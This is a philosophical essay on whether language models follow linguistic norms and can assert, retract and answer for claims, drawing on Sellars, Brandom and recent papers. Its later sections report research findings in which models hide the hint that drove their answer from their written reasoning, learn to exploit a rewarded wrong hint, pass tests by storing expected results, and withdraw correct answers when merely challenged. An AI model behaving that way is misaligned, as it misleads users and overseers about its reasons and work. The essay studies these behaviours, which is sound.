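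If the network gave "closed" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. Training lowers the loss, and no step in it depends on whether there was a bridge.

In the long run, this signal favours matching how often writers use each word. Suppose that in contexts the network can't tell apart, writers put "closed" seventy times in a hundred and "open" thirty times. If the network gives "closed" the probability *p* and "open" the rest, its average loss is −0.7 ln(*p*) − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*). This is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, 0.61 when *p* is 0.7, and 1.39 when *p* is 0.99. The loss is lowest when *p* is exactly 0.7, and would be even if all thirty uses of "open" were mistakes.

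In the second stage, developers often use people's preferences. Suppose a driver has asked whether he can cross. Answer *a* tells him that the bridge was closed this morning and that he should check before setting off, and answer *b* is just "Closed." Raters choose between many such pairs. The developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score *r*, and they turn the scores into the chance that a rater will prefer *a* to *b*:

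P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

With equal scores the chance is 0.5. If *a* leads by 1 it is 0.73, and if *a* leads by 2 it is 0.88. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the loss for this network, which is again minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. With a lead of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose *a* and 1.31 if she chose *b*. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it answered before. (A newer method leaves out the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the raters' choices.)

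Only the difference between the two scores matters, since adding ten to both would leave every probability unchanged. Training on this signal therefore teaches which of two answers is better, even if both are wrong about the bridge.

### The father and the training run

The table compares Sellars's trainer with the two signals.

| | The father teaching "red" | Prediction | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
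| Where the standard comes from | His idea of how people ought to use the word | What the writer happened to put next | Raters' choices, usually under the developers' instructions |
| What gets corrected | A remark about something they can both see | The probability of one token, given the text so far | A whole answer, in comparison with another |
| Material | A few words at first, some of them taught by pointing | Vast amounts of text, with little selection | Far fewer examples, chosen for the purpose |
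| Mistakes by the trainer | He can notice them and take them back | A misprint counts as the right answer | A rater's mistake raises the score of the worse answer |
| The learner's side | She can protest, and later ask why | No reply | No reply to the rater's choice |

Prediction, the first stage of training, is the least like the father's teaching. No developer thinks about how the model ought to use "red" when the network is trained on a novel. Janović and Babič (2026) observe in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* that a learning algorithm here takes over the community's role of establishing the rule. This makes prediction look more like the natural selection that shaped the bee's dance. But the text, unlike the bee's surroundings, came from people who had standards. An editor who strikes out "cloesd" enforces a norm and changes the frequencies that the network will match, so the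 norm partly explains what the network learns.

Preference training is much closer to Sellars's account. Developers decide how the model ought to answer drivers, and conclude that they ought to reward answers of that kind. The model's answers therefore come under an ought-to-be, as the parrot's "red" did once the ferryman had a pattern in mind. Sellars's learners acquire rules first as oughts-to-be and only later as oughts-to-do. Janović and Babič reverse this order in describing his view, but starting with oughts-to-do would exclude the two-year-old as well as the model.

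Janović and Babič distinguish three ways of following a rule. A speaker may know the rule and apply it, follow it without knowing that she does, or merely behave as if she followed it, as the Earth does with the law of gravity. People hardly ever talk in the first way, so Janović and Babič ask whether a model can do the second or only the third. They draw on the philosopher Paul Horwich, who holds that a word means what it does because speakers tend, in a law-like way, to accept certain sentences containing it in certain circumstances. For Horwich this tendency is a fact and not itself a norm, though it has consequences for how people ought to speak. A model whose use of "red" closely matches the community's seems to have such a tendency.

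But Horwich also considered requiring that the speaker correct herself, acting against her first inclination when it departs from the rule, though he wasn't sure this was necessary. Janović and Babič think that models do badly here because they revise an output only when somebody prompts them to. This is no longer true of many current models, which write out some working before they answer and may abandon a first answer as they do so, without any prompt. Whether this is the self-correction Horwich had in mind depends partly on the standard by which a model corrects itself, and that depends on what its training rewarded.

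### The case that models answer to the wrong norms

The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" argues that none of this training brings a model into the practice that Sellars and Brandom described. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, endorses the argument and develops it. It runs roughly like this:

1. A claim has its content because of what follows from it and what it rules out, in a practice whose members hold one another to their claims.
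2. Understanding a claim means being responsive to these relations as norms. Producing remarks that happen to fit them is not enough.
3. What a model acquires in training is a set of statistical patterns, at most a knowledge of which tokens tend to follow which.
4. No regularity, however intricate, amounts to a norm. (This is Brandom's objection to regularism.)
5. So a model only simulates understanding.

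Sambrotta adds that feedback doesn't help. When people correct a child, they assume she has made a commitment and hold her answerable for it. Rating a model's answers only adjusts its probabilities. So Sambrotta also refuses to compare models to toddlers who have half learned the norms of inference. On this view a model hasn't learned even part of those norms, because it responds to different norms, about how tokens occur together.

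The third step is the weakest. "Co-occurrence" describes older programs well, since they counted how often words appeared near each other. As Arai and Tsugawa explain, a modern network computes for each token how much weight to give each of the others it has read, and combines information from them in those proportions. Suppose a story runs, "The workers reopened the bridge at noon but forgot the notice, so when Anna arrived at one the bridge was". To predict the next word well, the network has to give "reopened" more weight than "notice". Writers usually continue with something that follows from what they have already written, so a training signal that concerns only tokens can still reward a network for getting inferences right, much as selection for well-fed hives produced the bee's dance.

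We can try to find out whether a particular model has learned an inference or a mere association. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) suggests that a transition between thoughts is associative if only non-rational interventions can change it. Someone who thinks of drowning whenever she hears the word "bridge" won't stop because we show her the safety records. She may need months of uneventful crossings. By contrast, the adult stops inferring "closed" from the notice as soon as he hears a good reason to. When a chatbot also stops, without any change to its adjustable numbers, that is some evidence of inference. A sceptic can say that the news about the workers merely set off a different association. To answer her, experimenters could invent words, rules and exceptions that appear nowhere in the training text, and see whether the model's conclusions still change when they should. Even success would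 not be conclusive. *How LLMs Might Think* warns that a model may have a capacity that requires inference, such as playing chess, without its own transitions between thoughts being inferences.

The fourth step is sound, but it applies to children as well as models. A finite record of sums doesn't determine a single rule for either a child or a network. If a child is nevertheless bound to add rather than quadd, it is because of what the people around her count as a mistake, and those same people use the model.

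The point about commitment is the best part of the case. A rater who prefers one answer to another doesn't expect the model to stand by it tomorrow, whereas the father expects his daughter to stand by what she says, or at least treats her as someone who soon will. But this is a difference in how people treat the two learners. A driver who presses the model for its grounds already treats it differently from the rater, though its training hasn't changed. So the argument gives a reason to doubt that training is enough to make a speaker, but much less reason to think that training on text teaches the wrong thing.

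### Understanding without feeling

Simonelli's "Sapience without Sentience: An Inferentialist Approach to LLMs" appeared in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy* in April 2026. Its title uses Brandom's terms, in which sentience is the conscious awareness that animals have and sapience is the ability to grasp contents that inferences connect. Sambrotta cites the paper for the proposal that sapience can exist without sentience.

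An inferentialist might find this attractive, because if grasping "scarlet" consists largely in knowing how it is connected with other words, then much of what there is to grasp is available in writing. A model that has only read about scarlet still lacks Sellars's language-entry transitions, since it can't respond to a scarlet lamp. But a person blind from birth can't do so by sight either, and we don't usually conclude that she has no idea what people mean by "scarlet". Brandom's remarks about Searle show that he, too, would allow sapience without sentience.

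Sambrotta could accept all this. According to the commentary, models lack both sentience and the standing of someone who can undertake commitments. Separating sapience from sentience therefore removes one common objection to the claim that models can think, but it doesn't show that they have this standing.

Arai and Tsugawa apply Brandom's theory of meaning to models in more detail. They think it suits models better than theories that start with a speaker's intentions, because Brandom explains the content of thoughts through the norms of language, so we don't first have to find out whether a model intends anything. They look in models for three things the theory needs: inference; substitution, as when we replace "the bridge" with "the only crossing" and see which conclusions still follow; and anaphora, as when "it" in a later sentence picks up "the bridge" from an earlier one. They conclude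 that models process language in a way that fits a theory in which meaning doesn't come from representing the world, though they admit tensions between a theory about reasons and a network that works with long lists of numbers.

One of their arguments begs the question against sceptics, who believe that models produce language without meaning. They reject the view that the meaning of a sentence lies in the conditions under which it is true, partly because that view would imply the sceptics are right, which they find counterintuitive.

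Arai and Tsugawa's account of truth raises a bigger problem. They propose a consensus theory of truth for models and base it partly on training with human ratings. Suppose all the raters believe that a bridge is closed, when it has been open since noon. They will rate the answer "It's closed" above "It's open." If truth here is only consensus, no one has made a mistake. The scorekeepers in Brandom's 1994 account could still say that everyone was wrong about the bridge. Arai and Tsugawa show that a model may contain something like Brandom's inferences, but ratings can't supply the kind of objectivity he wanted.

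### Following a norm and taking part in one

*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) starts from an exchange with GPT-3, an early text-only model. The model described green as refreshing and vibrant. When Schlangen held up two objects to the screen and typed a question asking which was green, it described green again. Many researchers would respond by adding pictures to the training. Current chatbots do accept pictures and would usually choose the right object, but Schlangen argued that pictures don't supply what matters most.

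Schlangen's example is a program that writes captions. From many labelled pictures it learns something like "If the picture has features of this kind, say 'There is a tiger'". Schlangen calls doing this reliably *norm conformance*. A person who says that there is a tiger also treats this as what one *ought* to say in such a case, and other people can challenge her. They can ask whether the conditions hold, since the animal may be a large house cat, or they can question the norm itself by replying "Says who?" Schlangen uses the term *norm participation* for treating norms as reasons that people can offer, ask for and dispute.

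He finds it throughout ordinary talk. In one study he cites, about half of the attempts to speak by children aged 12 to 18 months led to what linguists call repair, in which someone clears up a misunderstanding or shows how to say something properly. Another study, of several languages, found an attempt at repair about every 1.4 minutes. Open disputes over norms are rarer, but one reached the US Supreme Court, which ruled in 1893 that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit.

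Schlangen replies that asking whether a sufficiently accurate program would still need to take part in this practice assumes the data already contain a single correct set of norms. No data can permanently settle which plants are weeds, for example. Similarly, people may not yet have decided whether the bridge by the river, which is open to cyclists but shut to cars, counts as "closed". A model could learn how often people have called such bridges closed, but the cyclist and the driver have to settle what to call this one.

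Schlangen thought the systems of 2022 were capable only of conformance. Chatbots can now do much of what he listed. They ask the driver what sort of vehicle he has, give reasons for what they told him, and may object that "closed" is misleading if a cycle lane is open. Once a driver and a chatbot have agreed to use "closed" for "closed to cars", the chatbot will mostly keep to this for the rest of the conversation. Schlangen would call such an agreement between two people a local norm.

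The agreement often doesn't carry over to later conversations. The next driver's conversation begins from the same trained numbers, and unless the developers have given the model some record of earlier conversations, nothing the first driver said will affect it. By contrast, when the girl and her brother argue over whether a boat is scarlet or crimson, either may talk differently the next day, and in time the whole family may. The lack of carryover limits a model's part in changing a norm, but it results from how developers run models after training. It isn't a reason to think that text could not teach a model how to argue about norms.

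### If people complete patterns too

Sambrotta's third step contrasts a model's statistical patterns with a person's grasp of norms. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, however, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) think that people follow norms by completing patterns. They model a person as having a network like a language model in her brain, trained on the language and culture around her. She acts by completing a pattern that answers the question, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" So the adult at the barrier tells his neighbour about the bridge, and at a funeral he keeps quiet.

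The theory is meant to explain five facts about norms. They vary with context, and much of their content is arbitrary, since different societies manage well with opposite customs. People mostly follow them without thinking, and maintain them with sanctions that range from a frown to prison. Norms can also change quickly. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to a stranger. An explicit norm works like an instruction in the text a model is reading, and an implicit norm works like something training has stored in the model's weights. That would explain how a man can keep the right distance all his life without being able to say what it is, yet change his behaviour as soon as he reads a notice asking visitors to stand further back.

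If this is right, we can't object that a model only completes patterns, because the same is true of the neighbour. (The theory gives these imagined people no built-in score to maximise, so in that respect they are closer to a model that has been through only the first stage of training.) But Leibo and colleagues argue mainly that their theory explains as much as theories on which people choose whatever brings the greatest reward, and does so with fewer assumptions. This is a reason to take the proposal seriously, but it isn't direct evidence of what goes on in a brain. And because the theory models people on language models, it can't also serve as independent evidence that the two are alike.

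The theory is harder to accept as an account of rationality. Leibo and colleagues hold that being rational means meeting the standards of justification that one's community enforces, and that these standards could have been different. If the river people came to disapprove of anyone who questions a notice, the neighbour who has just seen the bus cross the bridge would be reasoning badly by their standard, and the theory provides no other standard by which he reasons better than they do. A critic could fairly say that this repeats the regularist's mistake for a whole society.

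This criticism doesn't rescue the third step, because Leibo and colleagues make two separate claims, one about how people follow norms and the other about what makes a norm of reasoning a good one. Sellars would have kept these apart, since he thought causes could fully explain norm-governed behaviour without explaining what "ought" means. Someone can therefore accept that the adult's brain completes patterns and still insist that he is right about the bridge only when it is closed, and she can say the same about a model. Leibo and colleagues also begin with people who already have a culture and acknowledge that they have less to say about how culture arose, so they don't fill the gap that Sellars and Brandom left.

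### What a proof checker rewards

Part of the second stage of training uses automatic checks instead of imitation or raters. Developers give the model problems, let it make many attempts, and reward the attempts that pass the check. For code, the check may be a set of tests that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. For mathematics, it may be a comparison with a known answer, or a *proof checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by stated rules.

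Arithmetic shows how training by reward differs from prediction. Suppose that in a collection of schoolwork, 60 per cent of pupils wrote that 68 + 57 is 125, and 40 per cent forgot to carry and wrote 115. A network trained to predict these pages does best if it gives 125 a probability of 0.6 and 115 a probability of 0.4. If developers instead reward 125 with one point and any other answer with nothing, the average reward equals the probability of answering 125, so it is highest when the network always gives that answer. This would be true even if nine pupils in ten had forgotten to carry. Similarly, when a proof checker decides the reward, a valid proof gets the point even if nobody has written it before, and a fallacy gets nothing, however popular it is.

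So this kind of training rewards correctness as well as frequency. Sambrotta's claim that even with feedback the norms that guide a model's learning "remain fundamentally statistical" is wrong about this kind of feedback. The procedure works by changing probabilities, but so does the father's teaching, since his nods and frowns make some of his daughter's responses more likely and others less.

Passing a set of tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, though. Suppose a developer asks for a program that adds, and tests it on a thousand sums in which every number is smaller than 57. A program for Kripke's operation quus will pass them all. Tests with larger numbers could expose this program, but however many tests she runs, some other wrong program would pass them. Any code that passes the tests earns the reward, including code that only stores the expected results. A proof that the program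 adds correctly for every pair of numbers would rule out quus, and a checker could verify it. But someone first has to define "adds correctly" in the checker's language, and the checker can't check whether that definition matches what the developer meant, so the standard still comes from her, as the standard for "red" comes from the father.

Most talk also can't be checked automatically. A program could use a traffic feed to confirm that the bridge is closed, but no program can verify that the news was worth interrupting a funeral for. For such questions, developers depend on raters, who reward what seems right to them.

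Training with a checker can also encourage self-correction. If training rewards only correct final answers, attempts in which the model catches its own mistakes will be rewarded more often, and the model will become more likely to catch them. A model that writes 115 in its working, rechecks the sum and changes the answer to 125 is much like the girl who says "No, orange." It has acted against its first inclination, as Horwich's condition requires, and has moved towards the right answer rather than merely the usual one.

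She may later ask whether her family is right to call scarlet and crimson by the same name. Training with a checker doesn't reward a model for asking questions like that, because the checker's verdict is final. We would learn more from a model that reported a faulty test when it could have earned the reward by writing code to pass it, since the reward could not explain the report. But the model might have reported the test because it had read some of the complaints about bad tests that programmers have been writing for decades.

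## Whether a language model can answer for what it says

If a language model reports a faulty test, the developer can reply, "Are you sure? The test looks fine to me." A human colleague would answer for her report, which roughly means that she would have to defend it or take it back, and that people would trust her reports less in future if she had been careless. A chatbot will usually produce a defence or a retraction too, but philosophers disagree about whether it is then answering for its report.

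### Tools that began to reply

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, philosophers drawing on Sellars and Brandom asked whether artificial agents had entered the space of reasons, and concluded that they were only sophisticated tools. Their examples were an online shop that recommends books, a program that taught itself to play Go, and a network that classifies photographs of skin. People do use what such systems produce as premises, as a customer may when saying, "I'll like this book, because the shop recommended it." But people also lock the door when the dog barks at a stranger, without holding the dog to account for false alarms.

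One argument for the tool view was that a customer can discuss a recommendation with a bookseller but not with the shop's program. A chatbot will now discuss the book for as long as the customer likes, so the ability to discuss a recommendation no longer distinguishes people from machines.

Another argument was that artificial agents undertake no commitments, because they don't seem able to see themselves as owing anyone a justification. This may still be true, but the best evidence for it was that recommender systems couldn't answer when questioned, and chatbots can. Anyone who thinks that chatbots also undertake no commitments has to say what is missing from their replies, and the defenders of the tool view admitted that they didn't know which ability would settle the matter.

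Their argument from opacity has held up best. A doctor who relies on a network's diagnosis can't check how the network reached it, so she can't defend it to her patient as she could defend a thermometer reading. A chatbot's stated reasons for its diagnosis help her only if they influenced the diagnosis, and finding that out takes experiments.

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that the complexity of deep networks doesn't prevent a system from being a rational agent. On his view, any system that can offer reasons and ask others for theirs has a place in the space of reasons. He is right about complexity, since the neighbour can't inspect the adult's nervous system either and relies on asking him questions. It is less clear whether offering and asking for reasons means making suitable moves or being bound by them.

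In *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, Marchettoni (2014) had earlier argued that talk of people's normative attitudes can be translated into talk of their dispositions, and that Brandom therefore fails to separate norms from regularities. If so, a machine with the right dispositions would have everything people have, but only because people would have less than Brandom claimed.

Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* distinguishes *norm-sensitive* systems, which adjust their output to the norms of a conversation, from *norm-responsible* speakers, who also recognise that the norms bind them and treat their claims as their own. Leighton thinks people are norm-responsible and language models are only norm-sensitive. If a user corrects a model that has named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model will produce an apology and the right answer, but it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation.

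Fenoglio (2026), by contrast, argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no ability of the model could settle the question. To undertake a commitment is to hold a position in a practice where others can challenge you, penalise you and withdraw your right to make claims, and in conversations with models only the people hold such positions. But people put one another in these positions by how they treat one another, so they could presumably put a model in one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might do so. They would first have to decide exactly which entity would hold the position.

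### A thousand conversations at once

Suppose a thousand drivers ask the same chatbot about the bridge at a quarter past twelve, and it tells all of them that the bridge is closed. The company runs many copies of the model, which share the same trained numbers, but each conversation has its own text. When one driver types that the bridge reopened at noon, the model withdraws the claim in that conversation, but the other 999 drivers still see the old answer.

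When a language model withdraws a claim, it is hard to say who has retracted it. If the speaker is the model as it runs in one conversation, it has retracted the claim properly, but it may be gone in ten minutes, and nobody can hold it to anything tomorrow. If the speaker is the trained network, it has retracted nothing, because its parameters have not changed. The service as a whole could do better if the company kept a shared record of corrections that every copy reads, or notified everyone who had asked. A newspaper corrects itself in much the same way, though its editors make the corrections.

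Leighton doubts that a shared record would be enough, because retrieving an old statement isn't the same as owning it. The system would also have to identify the statement as its own, let it constrain what it says later, and take responsibility for resolving any conflict by defending, revising or retracting it. These requirements are reasonable, but Leighton's further claim that better training won't close the gap, because it is conceptual, is harder to accept. Engineers could build a service that checked each new answer against its earlier ones and contacted the drivers it had misled. Leighton could still deny that the service recognised the claims as its own, but would then need evidence other than this kind of behaviour that people recognise their claims as their own.

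### Asserting for others, in part, or in play

A speaker needs to retract only if she has asserted something. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find serious reasons both for and against thinking that chatbots assert. Providing information is arguably part of what chatbots are for, and it helps to explain why they continue to exist. People also complain about falsehoods in a chatbot's statements but not in its stories. On the other hand, asserting seems to require understanding one's words, having beliefs and intentions, keeping track of what the hearer thinks, and being subject to the norms of assertion. Philosophers have proposed several ways to account for the reasons on both sides.

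One answer is that the model asserts things on somebody else's behalf. In 2013, Philip Nickel compared machine speech to that of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour, so that the request she makes is his. This account fits the case of a driver who books a ferry ticket through a chatbot, since the ferry company owes him the crossing. It also means that a thousand copies of the model can speak at once without causing a problem, because the company can retract for all of them together and customers can penalise it by going elsewhere.

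The girl's father wanted flour, but perhaps nobody at the chatbot company has any view about the bridge. Williams and Bayne object that in ordinary conversations with a chatbot there is often no clear candidate for the father's part. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, adds that a false statement wrongs the particular person who was told it, and that this person is owed an apology or an excuse. He imagines a household assistant whose manual warns that it is still learning. Its owner tells it to turn on the oven at six, it agrees, and he comes home to a cold dinner. Löhr thinks the manufacturer has nothing to apologise for, because the device isn't defective, but the owner feels that somebody owes him an apology. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we should broaden our notion of responsibility to include them, and he prefers to broaden it.

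A company can be liable for a particular false answer, though. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal in British Columbia heard his case in 2024. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. This liability doesn't make the answer the company's assertion, just as having to pay for a dog's bite doesn't make the bite its owner's act. So Löhr may be right that the account of speaking on another's behalf fails, even if he exaggerates the gap in responsibility it leaves.

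Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make *proto-assertions*, an idea they take from how children learn to assert. The two-year-old at the barrier already does part of what the adult does, and perhaps the model does too. But people who treat her remarks as early assertions expect her to answer for more of them next year. If a copy of a model stops when the conversation ends, it can't take on more responsibility later. It can retract what it said while the driver is still there, but any penalty he has in mind will fall on something else.

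Others deny that the model asserts anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and that people who talk to it are playing a game of make-believe, with the output as a prop. Joseph Weizenbaum built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum thought people like her were deluded. Mallory thinks she may only have been imagining, as an absorbed reader does. People can still learn from such a game. If someone says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we learn where it is by imagining a boot.

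On this account, there are a thousand games about the bridge, and a retraction in one of them is a move in that game. Penalising the chatbot would make no more sense than punishing a doll. The account depends on the claim that the output means nothing, which Stone and Stojnić give good reasons to reject. It also fits awkwardly with the drivers' behaviour. They turn their real cars round, and a driver who has lost an hour by doing so wants a real apology.

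Sambrotta similarly describes the outputs as simulated assertions, or "degenerate speech acts". If so, a simulated retraction withdraws nothing, however many copies produce it. That may be correct, but it doesn't explain what would make a simulated speech act a real one, beyond the normative standing that Sambrotta says models lack.

### Having something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and if the agents it deals with can sanction it. A network that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Models trained further for correctness may meet it, but they fail the second.

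Williams and Bayne give three conditions for a sanction, which here means a loss of credibility. Hearers must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when it gives a wrong reading. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but nobody would say that the users had sanctioned it, because nothing is good or bad for a thermometer. Butlin and Viebahn think a system could have interests only if it were conscious, or at least cared about something in itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to believe that current chatbots do.

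The thousand copies make this worse. If drivers stop trusting the chatbot, its developers may train a new version with different weights, and by then the copies that gave the wrong answer will have stopped running. The company loses money, but it is hard to find anyone else who is worse off for having said that the bridge was closed.

Still, the third condition may be too strict. A dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can assert that he hid the money, and he can lie about it. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is the kind of being that can be harmed, even if losing people's good opinion won't harm him. But if a speaker can make a claim with nothing at stake in it, we need a further reason to think that a speaker must be capable of having something at stake at all.

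In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue from moral responsibility that machines can't assert anything. They claim that we can make sense of blaming someone only if we can imagine her feeling remorse, and that we learn to tell remorse from irritation through faces, voices and bodies. We wouldn't know what signs of remorse to look for in something like a filing cabinet. Following Brandom, they treat asserting as an action for which the speaker is responsible, so a machine that can't be responsible can't assert. They say the argument doesn't depend on their account of remorse, as long as we agree that machines aren't moral agents.

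Sparrow and Flenady also conclude that a machine's statement gives people no reason to believe anything unless somebody accepts responsibility for it. This sounds too strong, because a water gauge by a river can give people good reason to believe that the water is high. They could reply that somebody installed the gauge and vouches for it. But a gauge with a long record of correct readings would still be evidence after its owner had died, even though people would have no one to complain to if it went wrong.

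### What the random draw decides

The thousand drivers may not even get the same answer to begin with. Before each random draw, the network gives every token a score, and a program turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the *temperature*, T:

probability of a token = exp(its score / T) / the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

Suppose the only possible replies are "Closed", "Open" and "Unsure", scored 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, so "Closed" gets a larger share.

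| Reply | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Open | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Unsure | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

At a temperature of 1, about a third of the drivers get something other than "Closed". At 0.5, about 13% do. As the temperature approaches zero, everybody gets "Closed". Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than 0.9. At a temperature of 1, this removes "Unsure" and leaves the other two tokens with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

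Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this kind of variation has nothing to do with choice:

1. Only an agent that makes commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To make commitments, an agent needs states that are about something for the agent itself, and not just for an observer. It must also be able to take its actions as its own.
3. An agent like this has the free will that responsibility requires.
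4. Language models have neither of these capacities.
5. So they are not morally responsible for anything.

A person who deliberately deceives someone has committed herself to a course of action, unlike a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Keshet thinks the random draw makes a model's output harder to predict without making it anybody's decision. This is right because randomness alone doesn't make something free, as the random decay of an atom shows.

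But the draw is only the last step. Suppose the driver adds that he has just seen the bus come over the bridge, and the scores change to 0 for "Closed", 2 for "Open" and 1 for "Unsure". The program draws in the same way as before, but now it will probably draw "Open". His news affected the answer earlier, when the network computed the scores. If anything in the model counts as responding to reasons, it happens there, and it would still happen if the developers set the temperature to zero. So we can't conclude that the model doesn't choose just because sampling isn't choosing.

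Keshet replies that even compatibilists require an agent to recognise reasons as reasons and to endorse what it does, whereas statistical correlations drive everything in a model, including the steps that some models write out before they answer. Keshet adds that a model learns to predict each token from other people's text, without generating its own text or correcting itself. That describes only the first stage of training. Later training can reward a model's own attempts, for example when a proof checker verifies them. A statistical process can also track which claims follow from which.

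Keshet's point about endorsement is more serious. Keshet observes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but they feel some pressure to resolve a contradiction when they notice it or a friend points it out. A model that has access to both statements will usually try to reconcile them, but when the statements are in separate conversations, neither copy of the model can see what the other said. So the example may show more about how companies run models than about what a model can do with a contradiction it has found.

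### Free will as a matter of function

In *Can AI Systems Have Free Will?* (2025), Christian List argues that a system has free will in a useful sense if we have good explanatory reasons to regard it as an agent with goals, which can choose between alternatives and control what it does. This can be true even if its program is deterministic. Frank Martela applied similar conditions in 2025 to Voyager, an agent that uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft. Voyager sets itself tasks, writes code to carry them out and revises the code when it fails. Martela concluded that it has *functional free will*, because we can't make good sense of its behaviour without attributing goals and choices to it.

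List and Keshet agree that randomness is irrelevant. They disagree about what follows when the most useful explanation of a system treats it as an agent. Keshet says such an explanation is convenient but leaves open whether the system's goals mean anything to it. List thinks that if our best explanations require an agent's choices, we have the usual sort of reason to believe those choices are real. List's view is stronger for a system like Voyager, because a player needs to know that it is looking for iron and will try another cave if this one has none, and a record of its computations would obscure that. But we can explain a single reply about the bridge by the driver's question and the traffic feed, and attributing a choice to the system adds little.

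But functional free will doesn't make a system answerable. Martela himself treats free will as necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. A fox deciding which of two henhouses to visit seems to have goals, alternatives and control, but nobody asks it to justify its choice, because it can't give its reasons or change course when they turn out to be bad. Researchers have begun to measure how well language models do both.

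### Whether the stated reasons move the model

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In other versions, the answer was hidden in data accompanying the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the models usually gave other grounds for the new answer.

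They also trained a model in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the wrong answer earned the reward. The model learned to give the wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions. In five of the six settings, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

These results bear on Davidson's point that a person may have a reason to do something but not do it for that reason. A model that follows the professor and writes a paragraph of chemistry has offered a justification that didn't produce its answer, or didn't produce it alone. Someone who refutes the chemistry may find that the answer stays the same, or that the model writes a new justification. For the doctor with the opaque diagnosis, such reasons would be worse than none, because she would pass them on to her patient. The figures are for models from early 2025 and concern hints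 that a model could easily leave out of its written reasoning. They don't show that written reasoning has no effect on the answer in a long proof, where a model may need the earlier lines to reach the later ones.

Other researchers have looked for self-knowledge more directly, with mixed results according to Fenoglio's survey. Models trained to have a certain tendency, such as taking risks, can sometimes describe it when asked. Jack Lindsey inserted a model's internal pattern for a known concept into its computation and checked whether the model's reports about itself reflected it. Some did, but Lindsey found the ability limited and highly unreliable. Fenoglio argues that even perfect reports would not amount to commitments, because they would show only that one state of the model causes another. That is true, but the results still matter when deciding whether to hold a model to its word,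 because asking a speaker for her reasons is worthwhile only if she has some idea what they are.

### Answers given up for nothing

Language models can also retract their claims too easily. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues asked chatbots factual questions and then replied to their answers, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. Also in 2023, Laban and colleagues gave ten models seven classification tasks and challenged their answers without giving an argument. On average, the models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell by about 17 per cent from the first answer to the last.

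Changing one's mind after "Are you sure?" can be reasonable, because people often ask when they know something. But if the challenges had carried useful information, accuracy should have gone up. A speaker is also still entitled to her claim when someone merely expresses doubt. The adult at the bridge would be a poor witness if he took back what he had read on the notice whenever somebody frowned. Sharma and colleagues also found that human raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so preference training may reward backing down when challenged.

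Varying the challenge would be more informative. Suppose one group of drivers gives the model a good reason to think the bridge is open, another gives a bad reason, and a third only asks "Are you sure?" If the model withdrew its claim 95 per cent of the time for the first group and 10 per cent for the others, it would be responding to reasons. If it withdrew the claim 95 per cent of the time for all three, its apologies would not be evidence that it had recognised a good reason. A model that never withdrew its claim would be no more responsive to reasons, even though it would look more confident.

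### People who invent their reasons

People do badly on similar tests. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but said they had chosen based on quality. None mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied it could have had an effect.

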